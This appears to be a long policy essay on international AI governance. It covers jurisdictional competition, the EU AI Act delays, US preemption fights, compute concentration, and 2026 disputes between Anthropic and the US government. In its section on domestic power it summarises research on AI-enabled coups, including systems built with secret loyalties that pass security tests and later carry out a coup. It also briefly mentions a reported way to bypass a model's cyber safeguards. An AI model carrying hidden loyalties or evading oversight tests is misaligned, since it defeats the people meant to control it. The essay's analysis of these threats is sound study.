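Some evidence suggests that international bodies can agree without a leader. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) describes an analysis of 1,041 policy documents from nine such bodies, including the UN, NATO and the African Union. Turobov expected them to split along geopolitical lines but found similar priorities, such as accountable algorithms and data protection. Their methods differed, however. The Asia-Pacific forum APEC relies on officials to approve uses of AI, for instance, while the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them. Turobov expects this convergence to outlast political quarrels because it came from shared problems rather than negotiation. But governments can share priorities and still disagree about whether to stop a particular model.

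The legal scholar Matthijs Maas gives the fullest account of these institutions in *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). He sees some advantages in a regime complex, including room for institutions to experiment and learn from one another, but stops short of recommending one. He compares centralised and fragmented designs and deliberately avoids giving a single blueprint.

Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, objects that the design of institutions cannot be separated from the question of who holds power. His review counts more than 400 uses of "we" in Maas's book, a word that hides the differences between states that could create such institutions, companies that might resist them, and everyone else. In a 2024 UN agreement, governments committed to making their digital laws comply with international law but only "called on" technology companies to respect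 human rights.

Chesterman thinks states have some power. American export controls have restricted other countries' access to advanced chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration also introduced controls on the weights of some advanced models, but the next administration declined to enforce them. A regime complex has no formal head, but the country with the most chips and the leading companies can often act like one, and its policies can change after an election. Large states and companies can also afford to attend every forum, while small countries and charities cannot.

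### Bengio's network of public laboratories

The same approach could apply to building AI as well as regulating it. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) proposed a network of laboratories in several democracies that would develop AI to defend people against "rogue AIs", meaning dangerous AIs that pursue harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended them to. The laboratories would be non-profits, funded mostly by governments but independent of them. Their rules would forbid using AI to gain military or economic dominance. They would share their progress with one another but keep much of it secret from everyone else.

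MacAskill's coalition would build one system under joint control, whereas Bengio wanted several systems of similar strength. If one democracy collapsed, or one laboratory lost control of its AI, the others could restrain it. This resembles Deudney's idea of mutual restraint. But Bengio's plan assumes that defenders with equally good AI can stop an attack. They might stop a computer virus, but a laboratory could still be too slow to stop an engineered pathogen.

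Bengio's network would also have something close to a head, a multilateral umbrella organisation that would coordinate the laboratories, set their safety standards and perhaps pool their computing power. This organisation would work with a more representative global body that would set safety rules for all countries.

It is unclear whether Bengio still supports the plan, although he later mentioned the paper in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal that works on safer AI. LawZero resembles one member of the proposed network, but without the partner laboratories or the umbrella organisation.

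### When a model fails one test and passes another

Suppose an American company's new model fails a safety test in Germany because it helps the tester break into a bank's computers, but passes a test by an institute in Singapore.

The two institutes would first need to find out why they disagree. Perhaps the company gave them different versions, or the German testers were more skilled. Each could repeat the other's test, and a third institute could check both. If one had made a mistake, the network could correct it without compelling anyone. This depends on openness, which is already scarce. Chesterman reports that the US government's checks on frontier models before release are voluntary and that its benchmarking process is classified, so a foreign institute could not repeat them.

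The disagreement might also be about how much risk is acceptable, which more testing would not settle. Each government could then act only within its own powers. European regulators might be able to fine the company if the model also broke the EU's AI Act. Singapore could change its mind. The United States could order the company to withhold the model everywhere if American law allowed it. The institutes could publish their findings, which might put off customers and insurers.

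How much protection this gives depends on the danger. If the model gave bad medical advice in German, banning it in Germany would mostly solve the problem. But a German ban would not stop criminals in Singapore from using the model to attack a bank in Frankfurt. If the company had published the weights, it could not recall the model.

The rule that links the institutes can therefore matter more than their number. Suppose five institutes each have an 80 percent chance of catching a dangerous model and a 10 percent chance of wrongly failing a safe one, and their mistakes are independent.

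| Who decides | Chance that a dangerous model gets out | Chance of blocking a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| One institute alone | 20% | 10% |
| Any of five can block release everywhere | 0.03% | 41% |
| A majority of the five | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| Any of five can allow release | 67% | 0.001% |

A majority of five does better than a single regulator on both counts, and anyone trying to capture the decision would have to control three institutes. But majority rule works only if the outvoted countries comply. When the harm crosses borders and nobody can make those countries comply, the network ends up in the last row, because the company needs only one country that will let it release the model. The company could also engage in regulatory arbitrage by choosing the country with the weakest tests.

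The figures assume that the institutes make different mistakes. A push for comparable results might encourage them all to adopt the same tests. If they did, they could all miss the same danger, and the network would lose much of its advantage over a single regulator.

In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, Stauffacher (2026) tries to solve the problem of compulsion by making only a small part of the system binding. States would agree on mandatory rules for loss of control and for biological, cyber and military misuse. The rules would apply only to models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP and had shown capabilities well beyond those of earlier models. Countries would cooperate voluntarily on testing methods and incident reports, and decide everything else for themselves. Stauffacher thinks most governments would refuse even these limited rules unless they also got access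 to the technology.

He takes banking as his model. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on stricter standards for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system and left most other banking rules to each country. The standards have no legal force until national regulators write them into law. Those regulators can also keep banks that do not comply out of their markets.

Governments could do the same with AI by agreeing to bar any frontier model that a majority of accredited institutes had failed. This would need no world regulator, and it would put pressure on any company that wanted to sell in those countries. It would have little effect on a company that gave its weights away, or on a government that built a model for its own armed forces.

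## Whether competition between jurisdictions restrains AI companies

If a government bars an unsafe model from sale, the developer may threaten to open its next office in a country with looser rules. Tiebout's model of local government relies on families being free to leave a badly run town, but the same freedom lets a factory owner leave a town that fines polluters. Competition between governments could therefore loosen the rules on AI companies, unless the companies need strict countries' markets more than those countries need the companies.

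### Sinn's selection principle

The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn expects competition between governments to work badly even if they are honest and competent. *The Selection Principle and Market Failure in Systems Competition* (Sinn 1997) argues that governments have in effect selected the activities in which private markets fail, which Sinn calls the selection principle. If governments then have to compete for mobile people and firms, the same failure returns between states.

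Banking is the example closest to AI. People who buy a bank's bonds can't easily see how risky its loans are. The bank can lose no more than its own capital, so it may prefer a gamble with a small chance of a large profit, because bondholders bear most of the loss if the gamble fails. Governments therefore make banks hold reserves. But in *The New Systems Competition*, Sinn (2002) points out that if many bondholders live abroad, a regulator can help its own banks at foreigners' expense by relaxing this rule. When every regulator does this, the result is a "competition of laxity". Sinn sees many signs that such competition contributed to the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998.

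The same could happen with AI if customers can't judge how safe a model is. Suppose a safety test costs a developer $10 million, and skipping it would cause $50 million of harm, spread evenly over the model's users worldwide. The test is worth its cost. But if the developer is based in a country with 5 percent of the users, that country would suffer only $2.5 million of the harm, so it would gain $7.5 million by letting the developer skip the test.

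A home country with 30 percent of the users would suffer $15 million of harm, so its government would keep the test. But it would drop the test whenever worldwide harm was below about $33 million, even though the test is worth having for the world whenever that harm exceeds $10 million. Both governments would be tempted to be too lenient even if the developer could not move. If it can move, a strict government also risks losing jobs and tax revenue.

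*Jurisdictional Competition For Quality Standards*, a reply to Sinn, reaches a similar conclusion about large countries. In Sinn's model, many small jurisdictions compete and standards fall to the lowest possible level. If a few large ones compete instead, standards settle above the minimum but below the efficient level. The reply also questions Sinn's assumption that consumers can judge a government's standards no better than they can judge the products. If consumers can learn which countries' standards to trust, competition may work better than a single common standard.

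Sinn's worst case is probably too pessimistic for AI because few countries host frontier developers. A hospital that buys AI could also learn which country's safety tests to trust. But its choice would do little to protect people harmed by AI they never use.

Competition between countries can also weaken antitrust law. Sinn's *The Competition Between Competition Rules* shows that a country can gain by repealing its own, because its firms can then form a cartel that takes profits from foreign businesses. Sinn expects countries to repeal their laws one after another until only one still has them. A government whose companies lead in AI has a similar reason to let them become dominant, since foreigners would bear much of the harm.

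Moving money out of a country can restrain its government very quickly. In autumn 1987 the West German government announced a 10 percent tax on interest income. The country had attracted a net 3 billion marks of long-term capital in the year before the announcement, and it lost 95 billion in the year after. The government repealed the tax four months after introducing it. The figures don't show whether citizens were restraining a greedy government, as Brennan and Buchanan could argue, or investors were escaping a legitimate tax, as Sinn could argue.

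Sinn approves of some rivalry between states. He thinks the contest between capitalism and communism had good results, but it took place behind closed borders, with governments learning by watching and imitating one another. Caplan and Hume relied on much the same mechanism. Sinn also warns that a central authority might do even worse than competing states. He sees the failure of competition as a reason to consider international rules, but not as enough to justify them.

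### How strict rules spread abroad

Competition can also make rules stricter, which the political scientist David Vogel called the "California effect" in the 1990s. Carmakers that wanted to sell in California had to meet its strict emission limits, and building every car to that standard was often cheaper than making two versions. Once exporters had paid for cleaner engines, they had a reason to ask their own governments for the same rule, because it would raise their domestic rivals' costs.

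In the 1980s, German carmakers already made cars that met American emission limits. They therefore strengthened their government's support for stricter limits across the European Community, which would give them an advantage over some European competitors (Perkins and Neumayer 2010, *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*). Perkins and Neumayer then looked for the same pattern in a large sample of developing countries. Countries that exported more cars and parts to places with strict emission standards tended to have stricter standards at home. Foreign investment in a country's car industry also made strict standards more likely.

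California has had less influence on pollution control in general. Fredriksson and Millimet's *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (2002) studied spending on pollution control in American states between 1977 and 1994 and found that California played "at best a minor role". One likely reason is that much of this spending goes on factories, and although California can keep polluting cars out of the state, it can't control how a factory in Ohio is run.

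Most researchers nevertheless doubt that competition generally weakens rules. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, the introduction to a collection of ten essays on globalisation and regulation, reports that virtually all scholars who have examined the supposed race to the bottom challenge it. The essays found some movement towards stricter standards, along with lasting differences between countries. This evidence suggests that competition often does not fail in the way Sinn's model shows it could.

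The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the worldwide version of Vogel's mechanism the "Brussels effect", because the EU is so often its source. According to Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, a jurisdiction can set global rules in this way only under certain conditions:

- It has a market too large for companies to abandon.
- Its regulators have the expertise and powers to enforce its rules.
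- It wants stricter rules than other jurisdictions do.
- It regulates something that can't easily move. European consumers stay in Europe, whereas capital can leave.
- Companies find it impossible or too expensive to make different versions for different markets.

The last condition matters most for AI. Training a separate frontier model for Europe would be very expensive, so a European rule about training could change the model that everyone uses. But a company can switch off a feature in Europe or launch it there later, so a rule about that feature may have no effect elsewhere. A developer that uses its most powerful model only internally doesn't need access to any foreign market.

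Even when there are many regulators, the Brussels effect can give one of them worldwide influence without a treaty, and Bradford thinks foreign governments can do little to stop it. But companies can escape this influence more easily than a global licensing authority's, because they can make a separate version for other markets or give up European sales.

### A game between governments and companies

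*AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) models both mechanisms in a single game in which governments and technology companies take turns. The model begins with one government and treats other countries' laws as fixed.

1. The government decides whether to regulate what companies do within its borders.
2. Each company complies, leaves the market, or moves the regulated activity abroad while still trying to serve local customers.
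3. The government either tolerates this evasion or extends its law to what companies do abroad.

Google avoided European copyright law when scanning books for Google Books by doing the work in the United States, where the law allowed more copying. It then let Europeans search the results. An AI company might train a model outside Europe for the same reason.

Governments can change the law when companies' activities abroad fall outside its reach. After a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails it stored in Europe, the US Congress passed a law in 2018 that lets American authorities demand data from American companies wherever they keep it. Lancieri and colleagues think companies evade rules fairly rarely, partly because they expect governments to react like this.

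In the full version of the game, other governments make choices too. A company that moves to a country with weak rules can share its gains with that country through jobs, high salaries and exports, which gives the country a reason to keep its rules weak even though much of the harm falls on its neighbours. Lancieri and colleagues call this capture. They use the word to cover more than a company taking control of a regulator, since the country's voters may be quite happy with the bargain.

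The outcome depends on how much governments disagree and how much companies lose by adapting their products to each country.

| Outcome | When it is likely | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Adapting products is cheap, and governments tolerate some evasion | Consumer protection |
| International harmonisation | Differences are costly, and governments want similar rules | Merger control |
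| Brussels effect | Companies want one version, and other governments don't much mind | Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers |
| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Online content rules |

For AI, Lancieri and colleagues predict fragmentation with occasional cooperation, because governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security. They expect broad harmonisation only if countries come to agree that AI threatens humanity. The leaders who joined Finland and Norway's call have moved towards that view, but they do not include the leaders of the United States or China.

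By late 2026, fragmentation described relations between China and the West fairly well. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy at the University of Chicago, reports that OpenAI left China in 2024 and that Apple removed generative AI apps from its Chinese store because of new rules. The United States, Europe and their allies are better described as multiple local regimes, where people mostly use the same American models, though some products reach Europe late. The pledges governments and companies made in Paris in November are an example of the occasional cooperation in the forecast.

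The EU wanted its AI Act to shape standards outside Europe, an influence known as the Brussels effect. Instead, Apple and Meta withheld some AI models from Europe, citing unpredictable regulation, and the EU postponed part of the law.

### Ireland and the delayed AI Act

Ireland shows how competition between jurisdictions can weaken a common rule. Its low taxes drew in technology firms, and Luxembourg and the Netherlands then offered matching incentives. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, gives the lead in most cross-border cases to the privacy regulator in the country where a company has its European headquarters. For Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok, that is Ireland. In a short ProMarket article, Lancieri and colleagues write that technology companies "successfully captured the Irish privacy regulator" and so prevented enforcement of the law.

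In two cases, the Irish privacy regulator was more lenient towards companies based in Ireland than its neighbours wanted, and a common EU body with power over it partly corrected this. In 2021 the body, a board of privacy regulators from across the EU, made it increase a planned fine on WhatsApp, which rose from no more than €50 million to €225 million. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion, then a record under EU privacy law, because the board overruled its proposal not to fine the company at all.

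The AI Act leaves less room for such leniency, because the European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models itself. But companies can also pressure the EU as a whole. Lancieri and colleagues report that European firms used the fear of falling behind other countries to get more favorable rules in the Act. In July 2025, dozens of companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years.

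In mid-2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new timetable.

| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 |
| Most other rules | August 2026 |
| Bans that the omnibus added | December 2026 |
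| High-risk uses, such as hiring | December 2027, instead of August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | August 2028, instead of August 2027 |

Competition from abroad was only part of the reason for the delay. European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 for the technical standards that would help companies show they were complying, and had published only one standard by October 2026. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that banks were glad of the extra time. The legal scholar Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

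ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* notes that the omnibus also expanded restrictions on nonconsensual intimate deepfakes and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It did not postpone the rules that matter most for frontier AI, the duties for general-purpose models. Europe has therefore delayed many of its rules without entering a race to the bottom.

### Why companies want one American rule

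American states can regulate companies based elsewhere. A developer in Texas has to obey California's consumer laws when it sells to Californians, and few large companies would give up that market. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and about 11 percent became law, according to The Stanford Review's *The Balkanization of American AI Policy*.

Technology companies have fought some of these laws one at a time. In 2024 they persuaded California's governor to veto a bill that would have required strict safeguards for AI development, partly by appealing to the innovation race. A year later California passed a narrower law that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York then revised its own law to be similar, so strict rules have spread a little in AI too.

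Many companies would rather have one federal rule. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to protect developers from state laws. Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns for a national standard, started that year with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws.

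In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a compromise draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports. In return, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

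By September, Senate negotiators were discussing something stronger. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) describes the draft as one of dozens of AI proposals in Congress in mid-September, when binding rules for developers still came mainly from the states.

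This campaign partly supports the critics of central authority, since companies would be unlikely to spend so much to replace many regulators with one if they expected that one to restrain them more. But a company might also accept strict rules and not want to follow fifty different versions of them. The Senate draft offers a way to tell these motives apart, because a company that only wants uniform rules should welcome a federal regulator with the power to block models, and one that wants weak rules should oppose it. Amodei, at least, has called for regulators with that power.

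### The promises at the White House

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company promised to adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent auditor assess whether these work, and set up a board committee to review the auditor's reports. The text leaves open whether to turn these steps into law later (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

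Trump called the voluntary accord on AI standards "morally binding", suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it, and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Hadshar and Davidson likewise think rival developers are good at noticing one another's misconduct. But noticing misconduct is not enough to stop it, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that sees a close rival has a reason to take fewer precautions. The accord might prevent this if the government could punish a company for breaking its promises, but a voluntary commitment doesn't give the government that power.

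Competition between jurisdictions seems to have had little to do with the agreement. All six companies are American, and no foreign government signed. The pressure came largely from within the United States. Rugaber and colleagues describe the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI, and CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) also notes growing calls for tighter controls. Voters can apply this pressure whether or not other countries compete with their own.

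### Which harms competition can discipline

Competition between jurisdictions works best when a company harms its own customers in a market it wants to keep. If a hiring system discriminates against French applicants, European regulators can fine its developer or ban the system. Moving to Singapore would not help the developer, because the customers would still be in France. Other governments can copy the rule if it works. A small country has less power on its own, since a company may decide that its market is too small to justify complying, but the country can join a larger bloc, as Ireland has.

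It is harder for governments to restrain a few dominant AI companies. The government of a large market can fine a dominant supplier or make it open its products to competitors. But the supplier's home government may want it to stay dominant, for the reason Sinn gives, and an importing country can't credibly threaten to ban a supplier it can't replace.

Foreign regulators can do even less about how a developer operates internally. Suppose a company guards its model weights badly, or uses an unreliable model to build the next one. It might not be selling the model in question, so other countries would have no sale to forbid. They could require good security before the company can sell its other products there, but they would struggle to verify it without access to the company's offices. In practice, only the home government could intervene quickly.

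Competition fails most clearly when a model harms people in other countries, because the government that permits the model may bear little of the harm. A global catastrophe is different because it would also harm the country that permitted the model. Suppose that skipping the $10 million test would cause an expected $5 billion of harm worldwide. A country that bore only 1 percent of this would still have an expected loss of $50 million, so even a selfish government should require the test.

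However, governments may disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and a developer needs permission from only one of them. A government that expects a rival country to release a similar model anyway also has less reason to stop its own company. More competition makes both problems worse. An enforceable minimum standard would address them, but only if it bound the government least worried about the danger.

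## Whether rivalry restrains governments when few states lead in AI

Defenders of rivalry expect it to restrain governments as well as companies. Whether it does depends heavily on how many rivals there are. Europe had more than a hundred states in 1300, whereas two states are serious contenders in frontier AI.

### How many rivals there are

Since 2022, 72 percent of new AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. These estimates are based on customs records and come from *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI.

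Economists often turn such shares into an "effective number" of competitors. They square each share, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total. Four states with equal shares would have an effective number of 1 / (4 × 0.25²), which is 4. For AI computing power, the squares of the American and Chinese shares add up to 0.72² + 0.10², or about 0.53. The effective number is between 1.8 and 1.9, no matter how other countries divide the remaining 18 percent.

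China's share is uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. At its middle estimate, these chips would make up about a third of China's computing power. But even if China's share were 20 percent, the effective number would be little more than 2. China is also unlikely to close the gap soon with its own chips. Huawei, its main chip designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

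Some smaller countries have a different kind of leverage. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Taiwan could therefore badly damage both contenders, but it could not easily replace them.

The United States also produces most of the leading models. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that it produced 40 notable models in 2024, while China produced 15 and Europe three. On an index that combines many tests, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

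The delay that matters most to other countries is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind closed ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a closed model first reached the same score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's testing centre, CAISI, make similar comparisons with different tests.

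| Open-weight models | What the test covers | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months | Raschka |
| Best models, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General ability | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

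NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute thinks the gap has narrowed from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July, was significantly below the frontier in cyber skills (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). Axios' headline about the announcement, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), therefore went further than the evidence. Raschka adds that companies may have reached a given score earlier with unreleased models, in which case the real delays are longer.

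Other countries therefore have two sources of good AI, but only one of them is consistently first. Several companies compete within the United States, and Epoch AI estimates that five of them owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but all five are subject to the same government.

### When one failure is enough

How much protection extra states provide depends on how many must fall to autocracy before people come to harm. Suppose four states lead, and each has a 20 percent chance of falling, the figure MacAskill and Hadshar used for their coalition. If the risks are independent, the chance that all four fall is 0.16 percent, as in their model. But the chance that at least one falls is 59 percent (1 − 0.8⁴).

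| Leading states | All of them fall | At least one falls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 36% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 89% |

Caplan's argument concerns the middle column. As long as one free country survives, people elsewhere can flee to it, compare their own government with it or download its models. Adding states makes it much less likely that all of them become autocracies, but it doesn't reduce the expected share of people living under autocracy, which is 20 percent in every row if the states are the same size.

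The right-hand column matters if a state that has fallen could use AI to dominate the others, because each additional leading state is then another potential conqueror. Let *d* be the chance that a fallen state dominates the others when at least one of the four is still free. The chance that everyone ends up under autocracy is then 0.16 percent plus 58.9 percent × *d*. A single world government with the same 20 percent risk would be safer than four rivals only if *d* were above about 34 percent. Nobody knows *d*, and it would be close to zero for most technologies, but people who expect the leader in AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage should put it much higher.

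The actual situation is worse than the one in the table because China is already a one-party state. If the United States and China are the two leading states, at least one autocracy is certain, and the chance that both are autocracies is the chance that the United States becomes one. The main safeguard would then be that neither country can dominate the other.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) proposes that democracies secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, mainly by tightening controls on China's access to chips. Anthropic would benefit commercially from such controls, but its reasons are worth considering. China's government already uses AI for censorship and surveillance, and a close race could discourage companies and governments everywhere from taking precautions. A longer lead would make Chinese domination less likely, but it would also leave the world closer to the first row of the table, with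 nobody able to restrain the United States if its government turned authoritarian.

### The order that cut off foreigners

In June 2026, Europe learned how quickly its main supplier of AI could cut it off. On 2 June, Anthropic gave organisations including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Claude Mythos 5, a model that can find and exploit software flaws. Defenders can use it to fix flaws in their own software before attackers find them. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey recount in *Access is Not Safety* that the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to end that access ten days later.

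The order also covered Fable 5, a new model that Anthropic sold more widely. It applied to all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's statement in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). To make sure it complied, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, including Americans (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)).

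The Commerce Department used export control law, which normally governs transfers of sensitive technology. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes applying that law to the mere use of a model as unprecedented. Anthropic said the government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use in finding software flaws. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that the company considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

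The government lifted the order on 1 July, after 19 days. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write that the reason given for the order had proved exaggerated. They do not attribute the reversal to pressure from other countries or to competition from Chinese models.

Foreign alternatives reduced the effect of the cut-off only a little. Four days after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model at the time. CAISI tested how far models could get in turning known flaws in Chrome's code into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, against 57 percent for Mythos Preview, the predecessor of the model Europe had lost access to.

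Two American models that the order did not cover also beat GLM-5.2. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 38 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41 percent. CAISI had turned off some safeguards on the American models, so the public versions would have refused some of this work. Still, Europe's most capable substitutes came from companies that the same government could have restricted next. GLM-5.2 was weaker, but no government could take it back from someone who had downloaded it.

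Orders like this one may hurt the American government over a longer period. Segal warns that overstepping could make partners mistrust American technology and slow its spread. Those partners have alternatives, such as the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Qwen by March 2026, according to Luong (2026) in *Two Loops*. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) thinks America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper, open ones. Losing foreign customers by treating them badly is the kind of pressure on a government that Brennan and Buchanan described. But that pressure may take years to build, whereas Anthropic shut off its models within hours of the order.

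### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The other test of 2026 concerned the US government's power over a domestic company. Anthropic opposed the use of its AI for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk to national security. They ordered federal agencies to permanently stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business.

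The courts have disagreed about this. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the government in August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record the government submitted to justify its actions "slim". Lin concluded that officials wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising them, and had no stated basis for thinking that the company would sabotage its own model.

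On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority found enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions, together with the unresolved contract dispute, could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor's open enforcement of its restrictions is not a supply chain risk under the law. Lin's ruling stayed in effect. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still pending in November (Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

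The government's side has a reasonable argument about reliability. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. An army would not want a supplier that might refuse in the middle of an operation. But that is a reason to buy from someone else, and a much weaker reason to stop a maker of aircraft parts from using Claude in its accounts department. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

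Other countries gave Anthropic little protection in this dispute. The company could not credibly threaten to leave, because most of the world's AI chips are in the United States, and Europe has only about a tenth as much computing power in operation as the United States does. The June order showed that Washington could also cut off the company's foreign customers. The restraint on Washington came from a domestic court, and only in one of the two cases.

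Anthropic had some leverage because the government needed its models. Segal notes that Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran even as the Pentagon made the designation. In June the company had reportedly placed half a dozen engineers inside the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations (Goldstein 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). This leverage would shrink if a competitor offered an equally good model without the restrictions, so competition between companies can help a government get round one company's refusal.

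### How rivalry can concentrate power at home

Conflict between states can also weaken domestic checks on a government. In April 2026, the appeals court in Washington refused to block the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" while the case continued. The court weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's choice of AI suppliers "during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. If rivalry over AI brings more conflicts, or one that never formally ends, courts may defer to governments more often.

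Rivalry also encourages secrecy. During the Second World War, the United States hid its atomic bomb project so well that Harry Truman learned the details only after becoming president in April 1945. A government that fears foreign spies has good reason to limit who knows what its best AI can do. The same secrecy keeps legislators, judges and rival officials from noticing if someone misuses the AI.

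In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Leaders who try to seize power today need help from many people, who can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

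Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. The leaders of an AI project could build secret loyalties into their systems, so that military robots pass every security test and later carry out a coup. Or a few senior people could keep the strongest models for themselves and gradually gain power by using them for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

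Rivalry between states could make each of these easier. A country that expects its rival to automate its army will want to do the same quickly, perhaps before anyone has decided whom the machines should obey. Rivalry can also encourage secrecy, which makes hidden loyalties harder to detect. Fear that a rival will copy or steal a powerful model is a respectable reason for limiting access to a few people.

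Anthropic makes a similar point about China, arguing that authoritarian rule has always depended on human enforcers and that AI may end this dependence. The argument applies equally to an American president. Rivalry may thus raise each state's risk above the 20 percent that the earlier calculation treated as fixed. If competition among four states raised each one's risk from 20 to 30 percent, the chance that all four fell would rise fivefold, to 0.8 percent, and the chance that at least one fell would rise from 59 to 76 percent.

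All of this concerns AI more capable than today's, and armies still consist mostly of people. Rivalry could also restrain governments. An army that worries about foreign sabotage has a strong reason to search its AI for hidden loyalties, and a government in a long contest may not want to drive away its best researchers by becoming more repressive. Which pressures prevail will probably depend a good deal on whether courts and legislatures can see what the military is doing with AI.

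### Open models and a third centre

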